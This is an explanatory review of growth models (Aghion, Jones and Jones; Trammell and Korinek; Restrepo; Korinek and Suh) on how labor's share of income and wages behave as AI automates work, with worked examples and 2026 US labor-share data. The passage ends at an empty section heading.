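# Wages and Labor's Share of Income under Full AI Automation: What Growth Models Say

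## What decides how much of national income goes to workers?

The labor share is the fraction of an economy's total income paid to people for their work. The rest goes to the owners of the machines, buildings, software and land used in production. For most of the twentieth century the labor share in rich countries moved little, and economists built their theories of growth around that fact. Some of them now ask what would happen to the labor share, and to wages, if machines could do all the work that people do. An answer about the labor share, the wage or the distribution of income among people does not settle the other two. For instance, a worker with a pension fund receives capital income as well as pay.

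Three works by growth economists address this question directly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest phase of automation that began at least 200 years ago, and ask how growth and income shares stayed so steady over that time. The paper first circulated in 2017 and became a chapter in a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume in 2019. Charles Jones has since posted a corrected copy, in which he thanks Philip Trammell for catching errors.

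In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2020), Trammell and Korinek start from Herbert Simon's failed 1960 prediction that AI would soon replace all human labor, and survey what growth models imply if something like it came true. This version is a long guide that explains its economics as it goes. The 2023 NBER version, which they last revised in September 2025, is shorter and more technical.

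The newest of the three, *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), presents a single model. Restrepo assumes that computing power can replicate any kind of human work, and examines how wages and output change as computing power grows without limit. He wrote the working paper, dated October 2025, for the NBER volume *The Economics of Transformative AI*. He discloses that he sits on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, an AI developer.

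All three works mainly describe the long run and cover the transition years in much less detail. None gives a probability or date for full automation. Trammell and Korinek explicitly decline to assess how likely their scenarios are, but they cite a median forecast from the prediction platform Metaculus that placed human-level AI in 2033.

### Pay, shares and output

Growth models begin with a production function, which gives the output from any quantities of the inputs. The simplest has two inputs, labor and capital. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs held fixed. In a competitive market, an input earns its marginal product. The usual reason, given by Trammell and Korinek, is that if a firm paid a worker less than that, another firm would offer more. No firm would pay more than the worker adds, either.

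The models also assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with a second earth, which would have the same labor and capital as the first and would presumably produce as much. Under this assumption, if every input earns its marginal product, the payments add up to total output. With two inputs, the labor share and the capital share (the fraction that goes to the owners of capital) therefore sum to one. If the model includes land, the sum also includes a land share.

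All three works assume this kind of competition when they calculate wages and income shares. In practice, a firm with little competition can pay workers less than the value they add, or charge customers more than its costs, and its owners keep the surplus. The models therefore don't capture changes in the labor share that come from market power.

The labor share and the wage are tied together by arithmetic:

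wage per worker = labor share × output per worker

The average wage equals the labor share times output per worker. This follows from the definition of the labor share, so it holds in any economy, whether or not markets are competitive. Wages can therefore rise even as the labor share falls. If the share halves from 60% to 30% while output per worker quadruples, the wage doubles. Trammell and Korinek's list of limiting cases in the literature includes a future in which wages are very high but make up almost none of total output.

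### What happens when capital becomes abundant

Machines can multiply much faster than people, so capital can become abundant relative to labor. How this affects labor's share depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input replaces another. If capital becomes 1% more plentiful relative to labor, its price relative to the wage must fall before firms will use all of it. With an elasticity of 2, that relative price falls by only 0.5%, so capital owners gain more from the extra quantity than they lose on the price, and their share rises. With an elasticity of 1/2, the relative price falls by 2% and their share shrinks. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the two effects cancel and the shares don't change.

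Economists call inputs gross complements if the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, and gross substitutes if it is above one. Trammell and Korinek illustrate both with consumer goods. Food and other goods substitute poorly for each other, so people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce. Factory goods substitute well for handmade goods, so people spent a larger share of their income on factory goods as these became plentiful.

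A small example puts numbers on this. Let output be

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where K is capital, L is labor, and ρ fixes the elasticity, which equals 1/(1−ρ). Hold labor at 1 and leave technology alone. The marginal product of labor, and so the wage, is then ½Y^(1−ρ). When capital is also 1, output is 1, the wage is 0.5 and the labor share is 50%, whatever the elasticity.

With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5. If capital rises to 100, its square root is 10. The average of 10 and 1 is 5.5, and squaring that gives an output of 30.25. The wage is half the square root of output, or 2.75. Workers earn five and a half times what they earned before, but their share of income has dropped from 50% to 9%. If capital rises again, to 10,000, the wage reaches 25.25 and the share falls to 1%.

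The table repeats the exercise for other elasticities.

| Elasticity (ρ) | Wage when K = 100 | Labor share when K = 100 | Wage when K = 10,000 | Labor share when K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (ρ = −1) | 1.96 | 99% | 2.00 | 99.99% |
| 1 (ρ = 0) | 5 | 50% | 50 | 50% |
| 2 (ρ = 0.5) | 2.75 | 9% | 25.25 | 1% |
| Infinite (ρ = 1) | 0.5 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.01% |

With an elasticity of 1/2, workers receive almost all of the income, but total income stays small because scarce labor keeps output below 2 no matter how many machines the economy builds. Workers in the third row receive only 1% of income but earn more than twelve times as much as workers in the first row, who receive 99.99%. The bottom row shows perfect substitutes, which are inputs that replace each other at a fixed rate. In this case, extra machines don't raise what a worker adds to output, so the wage stays at its starting level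 while output grows.

So the labor share is a poor guide to the wage. The wage also does not rise or fall steadily with the elasticity, since it is highest in the second row.

### Why the share stayed stable for so long

In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor observed that in industrial economies, output per person grew at a roughly constant rate over long periods and the labor share stayed roughly constant. Aghion and colleagues, who cite his 1961 restatement, consider this a good description of the United States for most of the twentieth century. Trammell and Korinek put the historical capital share across the developed world at about one third, which leaves about two thirds for labor.

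The table makes this puzzling, because capital per worker grew enormously over the period and only the second row, with an elasticity of exactly 1, keeps the labor share constant as capital grows. The standard explanation is that technology also made labor more effective. If capital rises to 100 in the first row, where the elasticity is 1/2, and each worker also becomes able to do what 100 workers did before, output is 100, the wage is 50 and the labor share is back at 50%. Effective labor has grown as much as capital, so neither has become scarcer relative to the other. According to Trammell and Korinek, this labor-augmenting technology has advanced by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. They say research went in that direction because inventions that make labor more effective tend to be the profitable ones when scarce labor holds back output.

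This account doesn't need an elasticity of exactly 1, and most of the evidence suggests the elasticity is no higher than 1. Trammell and Korinek rely on a 2022 review of published estimates by Gechert and colleagues, and conclude that capital and labor are "at least weakly gross complements" today. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman are the best-known dissenters, having argued in 2014 that the two are already gross substitutes. Trammell and Korinek respond by citing the direct estimates and arguing that if capital could already replace labor that well, growth should be speeding up and the labor share should be falling.

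### The American labor share in 2026

The labor share is falling in the United States. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0%, the lowest level since the series began in 1947, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The figure covers businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of gross domestic product. The same series peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). The Federal Reserve's Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, after decades in which the share was between 60% and 65%, EconoTimes reported in *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

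These levels depend on revisions to the data and, even more, on definitions. The bureau earlier announced a record low of 52.8% for the second quarter, in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Revisions to the national accounts must since have raised that number, because the new record low is 53.0%. Nobody can observe how much of a shopkeeper's income is pay for work, so the bureau assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. On a different definition, workers' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Commerce Department data reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

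Real pay has still risen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hourly compensation, after inflation, was 1.0% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. It was 10.8% higher than in 2017, while output per hour was 21.9% higher. The two series use different price indexes, so the gap between them does not exactly measure the fall in labor's share. But the overall pattern is consistent with the wage identity, which allows real pay to rise even as labor's share falls to a record low.

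On this evidence, the decline probably doesn't mean that capital and labor have become gross substitutes. It began in 2001, long before the current generation of AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reported that Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the recent productivity gains mostly to older automation, cost discipline and capital spending. Corporate margins also reached a record, and a competitive model can't measure how much of that reflects market power. Trammell and Korinek, who drew on work by William Nordhaus and an update of it to 2025, judged any rise in the capital share to be modest and easy to explain by other forces. The later 2026 figures make "modest" harder to defend for the United States, though they don't by themselves identify the cause.

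### Tasks and full automation

A single elasticity between labor and capital describes automation crudely because it doesn't distinguish adding more of the same machines from inventing a machine that can do a new kind of work. Task models make this distinction by dividing production into the many tasks it requires. In a hospital, these include reading scans, moving patients and sending bills. People can do all of these tasks, but machines can do only some. The fraction that machines can do, called the automated fraction β, rises as technology advances.

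Joseph Zeira's 1998 model is an early task model and the starting point for Aghion and colleagues. One unit of labor does one unit of a task until the task is automated, after which one unit of capital can do it. Zeira combined the tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 1, so each newly automated task permanently shifts part of national income from labor to capital. Two centuries of automation should therefore have steadily raised capital's share, but Kaldor's facts include a roughly stable one. Labor's share in a task model thus depends both on how many tasks machines can do and on how well tasks substitute for one another, such as whether more scans can make up for fewer nurses.

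Full automation means that machines can do every task at a finite cost, though people might still do some of the work. Restrepo writes that an economy with enough computing power could replicate any job, including physical work, but some jobs might take so much computing power that leaving them to people is cheaper.

If machines can do everything, the bottom row of the table seems the natural forecast, because labor and capital are then perfect substitutes, as Trammell and Korinek observe. If an economy instead automates a constant fraction of its remaining tasks each year, it gets ever closer to full automation without reaching it, and labor's share need not fall to zero.

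## Does labor's share go to zero as automation becomes complete?

In Aghion and colleagues' model, workers can keep two thirds of national income even as the fraction of tasks left to them approaches zero. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can do every task, and they find that labor's share tends to zero under most standard assumptions.

### From Zeira's model to complementary tasks

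Zeira's model multiplies the quantities of all the tasks together, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. The powers sum to one. Capital does the automated tasks and people do the rest, so output simplifies to

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where A is the general level of technology and α is the combined weight of the automated tasks. The capital share is also α. If all tasks matter equally, automating another 10% of them moves ten percentage points of national income from workers to the owners of capital, however much capital there is. The labor share therefore reaches zero exactly when automation is complete.

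Automation also raises growth in this model, because some of the extra output is invested in more capital. If A grows at rate g, output per worker grows at g/(1−α) in the long run. A rise in α from one third to one half would lift growth from 1.5g to 2g. Neither growth nor the capital share rose like this in the twentieth century. One fix, proposed by Acemoglu and Restrepo in 2016, is that people may invent new tasks for labor as fast as they automate old ones, which would keep the automated fraction constant.

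Aghion and colleagues instead changed how the tasks combine. They made them gross complements, with a negative ρ, so that output depends heavily on whatever is scarcest. (The printed chapter has ρ > 0 at this point, a typo that Jones marks in his corrected copy.) Capital spreads evenly over the automated fraction β of tasks, and labor over the rest. Each automated task gets K/β units of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1−β) units of labor. With A set to 1, output is

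Y = [β(K/β)^ρ + (1−β)(L/(1−β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The marginal product of capital is β^(1−ρ) × (Y/K)^(1−ρ). Multiplying it by K/Y gives the capital share, β^(1−ρ) × (K/Y)^ρ. The labor share has the same form, with 1−β in place of β and L in place of K. Dividing one by the other gives

capital share / labor share = (β/(1−β))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

The two factors on the right push the capital share in opposite directions. Automating more tasks increases β/(1−β), which raises the capital share, as in Zeira's model. But because ρ is negative, growth in capital per worker lowers the capital share. More capital makes automated goods cheaper, and people don't buy enough extra to offset the lower price, so spending shifts toward goods that still need human work.

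This is a version of Baumol's cost disease. In 1967 William Baumol observed that sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take up a growing share of the economy, while the share of fast-improving sectors such as farming shrinks. Aghion and colleagues suggest that automation may be the reason productivity grows faster in some sectors.

### A race between automation and capital

An example with ρ = −1 shows how the race can end in a draw. The table holds labor at one worker.

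| Automated fraction | Capital per worker | Output per worker | Capital share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.67 | 33% | 1.78 |
| 90% | 162 | 66.7 | 33% | 44.4 |
| 99% | 19,602 | 6,667 | 33% | 4,444 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 926 | 91% | 86 |

In the first three rows, capital grows just fast enough to offset automation's effect on labor's share. If capital had risen from 2 to 162 without any new automation, the capital share would have fallen from 33% to less than 1%. Automating tasks until β reaches 90% brings it back to 33%. In the last row, automation is the same as in the row above, but capital has not kept up, and labor's share is only 9%.

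Workers can keep two thirds of income while doing only 1% of the tasks because all their time goes to that 1%, so each remaining task gets a hundred times as much labor as it would if people did everything. Automation in this model therefore works like a technology that makes labor more effective, while capital is spread more thinly over a wider range of tasks. This result surprised Aghion and colleagues, who note that one might have expected automation to make capital more effective.

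With ρ = −1, holding the shares steady requires about a hundredfold rise in capital per worker for each tenfold cut in the fraction of tasks left to people. So labor's share depends on how quickly automation proceeds compared with investment. Aghion and colleagues say economists don't know enough to specify what drives the pace of automation, so they assume different paths for β and simulate the consequences.

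### What the simulations show

The best-known simulation starts with no automation and then automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. As a result, labor's effectiveness grows by 2% a year. Growth becomes steady, and the capital share rises from zero and levels off at around one third, even as the automated fraction approaches 100%. An economy could thus come arbitrarily close to full automation and still match Kaldor's facts.

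In the limit, the capital share is (s/(g+δ))^ρ, where s is the fraction of output invested, g is now the growth rate of output and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Suppose ρ is −1, investment is 21% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year. Automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year then produces 2% growth and a capital share of one third. Automating 4% a year produces 8% growth and a capital share of 62%. Automating 8% a year raises the capital share to 100%, so labor can lose its entire share even if some tasks always remain that machines can't do. In a footnote, Aghion and colleagues credit Restrepo with working out that labor's share can vanish if automation is too fast relative to investment.

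The steady result also requires automation to be the only kind of technological progress. Aghion and colleagues consider this too extreme, since machines also improve at tasks they already do. For example, the tractor replaced the plow, and later machines added satellite guidance. In a simulation with 2% annual progress of this general kind, they chose a path for automation that held the capital share constant for 150 years, but growth accelerated. They call the required path a knife-edge condition, which makes it a weak basis for expecting stable shares.

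Their last simulation alternates between 30 years of automation and 30 years without any, while general technology improves by 0.4% a year throughout. The capital share rises in the automating periods and tends to fall in the others. At year 100 the capital share is high and growth is low, which they find "at least superficially similar" to recent American experience. But changing the parameters produces many other patterns, including a future capital share that is higher or lower than at year 100. The model can therefore reproduce the recent pattern, but this falls well short of evidence that automation caused it.

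### The industry evidence

If automation raises capital's share of income, that share should rise most in the industries that automate most. Aghion and colleagues found that the American capital share had risen since about 2000 in many industries, including farming, construction, chemicals, car making, telecommunications and retail. In education, health and government, it fell a lot between 1950 and 1980, then was stable or rose slightly after 1990. They don't explain the earlier fall.

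Any effect of robots on capital's share of income should be clearest in car making, which bought more than 56% of new industrial robots in 2014. The next-largest buyer, computers and electronics, bought less than 12%. In transportation equipment, which includes cars, aircraft and ships, the capital share rose substantially in the United States, France, Germany and Spain. But it fell in Italy and the United Kingdom after 1995. By 2014 it ranged from around 20% in the United Kingdom to more than 50% in the United States, a gap that seems too large for robots to explain.

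They found little correlation between robot adoption and changes in the capital share across American industries from 2004 to 2014. In a more formal study of data from 1993 to 2007, Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels also found no systematic relationship. These data neither confirm the model nor count strongly against it, because robots were still a small part of the economy, and weaker unions, greater market power and the growth of highly profitable "superstar" firms could also have changed the shares.

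### Automating the last 1% of tasks

Suppose that in the economy with 99% of tasks automated and 19,602 units of capital per worker, machines become able to do the last 1%, and one machine replaces one person in every task. Labor and capital are now perfect substitutes, and output is their sum. Output rises from about 6,667 to 19,603 because firms can move machines into the tasks that were limiting it. Labor's share falls from two thirds to about 0.005%, and the wage falls from about 4,444 to 1 because an extra worker now adds only as much output as an extra machine.

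The exact wage depends on the assumption that one person does the work of one machine. If a person could do the work of 100 machines, the wage would be 100, and labor's share would still be only about 0.5%.

Labor can lose most of its share of income before every task is automated. With capital still at 19,602, labor's share would fall to about 2% if machines took over nine tenths of the remaining tasks and left people with 0.1% of all tasks. To keep labor's share at two thirds, capital would have to rise to about two million per worker. In the steady simulation, capital growth protects workers as the set of human tasks shrinks, but that protection ends once no human tasks remain.

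It can also end earlier. The formula for the shares applies only if capital is plentiful enough that firms don't want people doing automatable tasks. At 99% automation, this requires at least 99 units of capital per worker. With only 50, firms would have people do some of the automatable tasks, and an extra worker would again be worth no more than an extra machine, so labor's share would be about 2%. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2024 paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh for the general point that automation has the same effect as full automation if it permanently outpaces capital accumulation.

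### When capital can replace labor across production

Trammell and Korinek's general result, that labor's share tends to zero, doesn't depend on a task model. When capital and labor are perfect substitutes, output is AK + BL, where K is capital, L is labor, and A and B measure their productivity. Labor's share is then BL/(AK + BL). Because machines can build more machines, K keeps growing while the number of people stays fixed, so the share tends to zero even if technology doesn't improve. If research then concentrates on improving machines, as Trammell and Korinek expect once labor is no longer the bottleneck, the share falls faster.

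Labor's share also tends to zero if capital and labor are gross substitutes but not perfect ones, as in the earlier example with an elasticity of 2. A limited supply of land doesn't prevent this in their main version with land, where landowners receive a constant share of income and labor's share of the rest still tends to zero.

They find an exception when machines can make more machines without human help, but consumer goods need both people and machines, combined with an elasticity of exactly 1. Consumption can then grow rapidly while labor keeps a constant share. They set this case aside because it relies on that exact elasticity. If the elasticity in consumer goods were above 1, labor's share would fall as before, and if it were below 1, scarce labor would hold back consumption. The phrase "across production" therefore matters to the result, because self-replicating machines are not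 enough if they remain poor substitutes for people in making consumer goods.

### Why rising wages could bring full automation anyway

Trammell and Korinek argue that full automation can happen without a technological breakthrough, as long as machines can do all work at some fixed cost, however high, and the economy grows enough. In their model, firms can use capital either as equipment for workers or as robots that replace them. One unit of capital used as a robot does the work of θ people. The elasticity of substitution between equipment and work is 1, and α is equipment's share of income.

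At first, robots are too expensive. As the economy grows, workers become scarcer relative to equipment and their wages rise, while the cost of a robot stays the same. Before any robots exist, an extra unit of equipment adds αY/K to output and an extra robot adds θ(1−α)Y/L. Robots become worth building once the second amount exceeds the first, which happens when

K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1−α)

If α is one third and it takes 100 units of capital to replace one worker, the threshold is 50 units of capital per worker. An economy that starts with 10 units per worker and increases that by 2% a year would reach the threshold in about 80 years. If replacing a worker took ten times as much capital, the economy would still reach the threshold, but about 116 years later.

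Labor's share stays at two thirds until capital per worker reaches the threshold. Beyond that point, people and robots are interchangeable at the margin, and labor's share is L/(L + θK). The share falls to about 17% when capital per worker is ten times the threshold, and to 2% at a hundred times. Trammell and Korinek conclude that at some point the economy will probably grow while labor's share collapses, and that governments would struggle to steer technology away from this outcome permanently.

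The argument requires capital per worker to grow until it reaches the threshold. In this model, that takes continued technological progress, because without it the returns to extra equipment would diminish and capital per worker could settle below the threshold. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a model in which tasks are complements but data make capital more productive over time. Eventually, the ability of machines to replace people within each task outweighs the complementarity between tasks.

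### New tasks and automated research

The strongest historical reason to doubt this outcome is that economies keep creating new work. Web developers and data scientists do jobs that nobody did a century ago. Trammell and Korinek accept that new work has partly offset automation, and they warn that forecasts based on today's tasks may underestimate how far away full automation is, since new and often more complex tasks keep appearing.

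But they don't think new tasks can protect labor's share forever. Every task people can do draws on a finite set of physical and mental capabilities. Once machines have all these capabilities, they can do any new task as soon as it is invented. This seems right about what machines could do, but it doesn't settle the demand question of whether customers would accept a machine in every role.

Trammell and Korinek expect labor to keep a positive share of income if AI does all the research but firms still need people to produce goods. Better technology would make those people more productive, and labor would remain the scarce input. In one standard growth model, with estimates from 2020, automating research raises long-run growth only from one third of the population growth rate to one half of it.

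AI researchers could make the transition to full automation much faster. By one estimate, if AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Research on that scale could bring forward the machines that automate production, and labor's share would be safe only until those machines arrived.

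### Signs of the switch in economic data

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) proposed tests for whether an economy is nearing such a switch and concluded that the switch was not near. Three of the six tests in the published 2021 version check whether capital and labor have become gross substitutes, whether productivity growth is rising, and whether capital's share of income is rising. The other three examine the ratio of capital to output, the share of information technology in capital, and productivity gains that official statistics miss.

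In September 2025, Trammell and Korinek judged that the tests still showed no sign of a switch. Capital and labor remained gross complements, growth was not rising, and information technology's share of capital was not surging. They also found little evidence in robot and computer supply chains that machines were close to reproducing themselves without human labor.

Newer data are more mixed. A team that includes Trammell maintains the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which follows 12 indicators, three of them from Nordhaus's list. In July 2026, the team rated the capital share and the share of software and research in business capital as strong evidence of a transformation. It rated four indicators, including information equipment's share of all equipment, as mild evidence, and six, including growth in output and productivity, as neutral. The team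 saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

The capital share's strong rating is less striking than it sounds, because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab compares recent values with a range centered on the indicator's 2010 level, so a long upward trend can earn the rating without any recent acceleration. In later data, the labor share index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) was 1.6% lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but labor productivity grew by only 2.1% over the same period, according to the BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. A switch to machine-driven growth should raise both the capital share and productivity growth, and so far only the capital share has clearly risen.

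These tests are better at confirming a switch than at predicting one. In Trammell and Korinek's robot model, labor's share doesn't move until robots become profitable, so the data would look normal until then. They similarly argue that automated research could transform the economy within a few years of having almost no visible effect on the statistics.

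## What are workers paid once machines can do all work?

Labor's share tends to zero in all four main cases that Trammell and Korinek consider, but wages can soar, stagnate or fall. In each case, capital grows faster than the population, and research shifts from making workers more productive to improving machines.

| Labor and capital are | Is land a limit? | Labor share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
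| Gross but imperfect substitutes | No | Tends to zero | Rises rapidly |
| Perfect substitutes | No | Tends to zero | Stagnates |
| Gross but imperfect substitutes | Yes | Tends to zero | May rise or fall |
| Perfect substitutes | Yes | Tends to zero | Tends to zero |

The results without land match the earlier numerical example, in which more capital raised the wage when the elasticity of substitution was 2 but left it unchanged when machines and people were perfect substitutes.

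Land holds wages down because a growing number of machines must share a fixed amount of it, so each extra machine or worker adds less output. Trammell and Korinek combine land with the other inputs at an elasticity of substitution of 1. Wages then rise only if ρ, which measures how well capital replaces labor, is smaller than the share of income that doesn't go to land. They put the income share of natural resources today at less than 5%. If land receives 5%, wages rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is below 20, so land would make wages fall only if machines were very close substitutes for people. Even with perfect substitutes, wages would fall slowly, by about 30% for a thousandfold increase in output under their formula.

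### How better robots can lower wages

Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the newcomers have different skills from the existing workers, those workers gain as a group, though some of them may lose. If the newcomers have the same skills, wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough equipment for everyone. So without a fixed factor such as land, just adding machines can't lower total wages.

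Making robots better can lower them, however, because robots compete with workers for capital. In Trammell and Korinek's example, owners can use capital either as robots that produce without people or as equipment for workers. When robots improve, owners move capital out of equipment until the two uses earn the same return. Workers then have fewer tools and add less to output. Once robots are in use, the wage is proportional to

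B / A^(α/(1−α))

where A is the productivity of robots, B is the productivity of workers and α is equipment's share of income in the sector that employs people. If α is one third, doubling the productivity of robots cuts equipment per worker by 65% and the wage by 29%, even though total output rises. To keep the wage from falling, B has to grow at least half as fast as A.

### Wages that rise and then fall

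In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages change on the way to full automation. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task people can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs for each. As technology advances, machines can do tasks that require more computation. The tasks are gross complements, as in Aghion and colleagues' model.

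Automating a task raises output, which pushes wages up, because plentiful machines take over work that was limited by a shortage of people. But it also crowds workers into the remaining tasks, where each extra worker adds less. The gain from higher output is larger at first, but the crowding eventually outweighs it. In one example with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.2, wages rise until machines can do just over 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%, reaching their lowest point when 9% of tasks still require people.

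Korinek and Suh also simulated an economy that starts with a labor share of 66% and reaches full automation in 20 years. Wages rise slightly, collapse before the 20 years are up, and then stay flat while the economy grows by 18% a year. Their parameters imply that the wage falls by nearly two thirds, from about 1.4 to 0.5. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that only people can do. Wages collapse again, but begin to recover around year nine, once the economy has built enough capital to make labor scarce again.

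Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise robust, but they caution that the final wage depends on how much a worker would add in an economy where machines do everything. This can't be measured today because people work mainly in tasks that machines can't do. Korinek and Suh assume that one worker would then be worth one machine. Their starting data would fit equally well if one worker were worth four machines, but the final wage would then be 2.0, higher than at the start. The size of the collapse, and even whether pay ends up lower than today, therefore depends mostly on this assumption.

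Wages also rise and then fall with automation in more general models. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, proved that in a competitive economy with constant returns, the labor share that maximizes wages depends only on capital per worker. If labor's share is above that level, more automation raises wages while lowering the share.

### Restrepo's premises

Restrepo gets a more definite answer by measuring people and machines in the same unit, compute, the economy's capacity to perform computations. He assumes that total compute grows without limit and that every kind of work requires a finite amount of it, so machines with enough compute can do any job. For physical work, he counts the necessary energy as part of compute and assumes that computers can control the machinery.

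Restrepo then distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand for output to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, logistics and science. Supplementary work need not expand for output to keep growing, and its price need not rise forever. As examples, he suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

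Machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did a bottleneck task, its supply would stay fixed while growing compute expanded everything else. Its price would then rise until it was worthwhile for firms to use compute for it.

This seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, David Ricardo's explanation of why two countries gain when each specializes in what it does relatively best. In *We Wont Be Missed*, his slides on the paper, Restrepo imagines machines making bread and people making wine. As compute grows, the economy would have more and more bread but no more wine. If the economy needs both, it does better to use some of the compute for wine. Ricardo's principle allows for this, because a large enough country produces both goods and sets their relative price. People can still specialize in wine, but they have to compete with machines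 that also make it.

### Why pay has a ceiling

Once machines do some of every bottleneck task, a worker is worth the compute it would take to replace them. Suppose each unit of output takes one worker-year of bookkeeping and one of plumbing. Replacing a bookkeeper for a year takes 10 units of compute, and replacing a plumber takes 100. The economy has 10,000 units of compute and 10 workers who can do either job.

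All 10 workers should be plumbers, because each then saves 100 units of compute instead of 10. Together they are equivalent to 1,000 units of compute, which brings the economy's total to 11,000. A unit of output takes 110 units of compute, so the economy produces 100 units of output. One more plumber would free enough compute to produce another 0.91 units of output, so the wage is 0.91 and labor's share is 9%. If compute grows to a million units, output rises to 9,100, but another plumber still frees only 100 units of compute, so the wage stays at 0.91 and labor's share falls to 0.1%.

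The general formula, if all work is bottleneck work, is

Y = p × (Q + H)

where Q is total compute, H is the compute needed to replicate all workers, and p is the output from one more unit of compute. Restrepo values each worker at the most computationally demanding task that the worker can do, and calls the result compute-equivalent units. Under constant returns, output is proportional to the combined total of compute and labor. This is the case of perfect substitutes again, but Restrepo derives it from his premises, and it holds even if compute and labor multiplied each other's value before full automation.

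People who do supplementary work that firms haven't automated earn less than the cost of the compute that could replace them, because firms would switch to compute if pay reached that level. Supplementary work can therefore provide lasting jobs, but its pay can't grow without limit.

The ceiling is constant only if p is constant, so the prediction of flat pay assumes that technology no longer raises the value of compute. In an extension, Restrepo lets compute do scientific work as well, and the resulting technology multiplies the output of both people and machines. His formulas imply that wages then grow as fast as technology. For example, if compute grows 30% a year and technology 10%, output grows 40% and wages 10%. Workers get steadily richer, even though labor's share still tends to zero.

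### How small labor's share could get

In Restrepo's model, labor's share of income is at most H/(Q + H), where H is the combined computing power of human brains and Q is that of machines. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second. At 10^17 each, 8 billion people give an H of 8 × 10^26. Labor's share is then at most about 44% if Q is 10^27, and about 0.08% if Q is 10^30.

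Existing compute is far below these levels. Restrepo puts it at 10^21 operations per second, equivalent to only 10,000 people. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists an H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes the total about 3 × 10^22. This is 30 times Restrepo's figure but equivalent to only 300,000 people, so the limit on labor's share is almost 100% today.

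Labor's share could fall quickly, though. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, the stock would reach 10^27 in about nine and a half years and 10^30 in about 16 years. These dates depend much more on whether compute can keep tripling than on the estimate for the brain. If replicating a worker took ten times as much compute, labor's share would follow the same path about two years later.

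### What the no-AGI zone guarantees

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. Suppose 1% of workers, with the same mix of skills as everyone else, moved to a zone without AI and produced as people did before. Under constant returns, they would produce 1% of what the whole workforce used to produce. The rest of the economy would lose the output they had been adding, which equals their wages. If those wages were lower than what they could produce in the zone, moving them would raise total output. But competitive markets already maximize output, so their wages must be at least as high as before AGI. In the plumbing example, 10 workers without machines would produce 5 units, or 0.5 each, which is less than the wage of 0.91.

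This guarantee covers total wages, so workers with some skills can still lose. Restrepo also starts from an economy with no compute and no automation, rather than from today's economy. In the earlier example of automating the last 1% of tasks, the wage is 1 without any automation and 4,444 just before the final step. Full automation returns it to 1, so workers lose more than 99.9% of their pay even though the guarantee holds.

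In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make the same point about workers under today's partial automation. They cite research by David Autor and Thompson showing that wages have tended to fall when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

The guarantee fails once land is taken into account, because people in the zone would need land for farms and buildings and would have to compete for it with the AI economy. If they moved there, the rest of the economy would lose the output of that land as well as their labor, so their wages could be lower than before AGI even if the economy were efficient. Restrepo acknowledges this but replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents combined still couldn't fall. But the combined total protects only workers who own land. Equipment causes a similar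 problem in Trammell and Korinek's robot example, because workers in the zone would have to compete with robots for capital.

Korinek and Suh's simulations suggest that a fixed factor could affect wages early. In their slowest scenario, which automates 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages rise forever. When they add a fixed factor that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than a unit of capital.

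### Smooth and abrupt transitions

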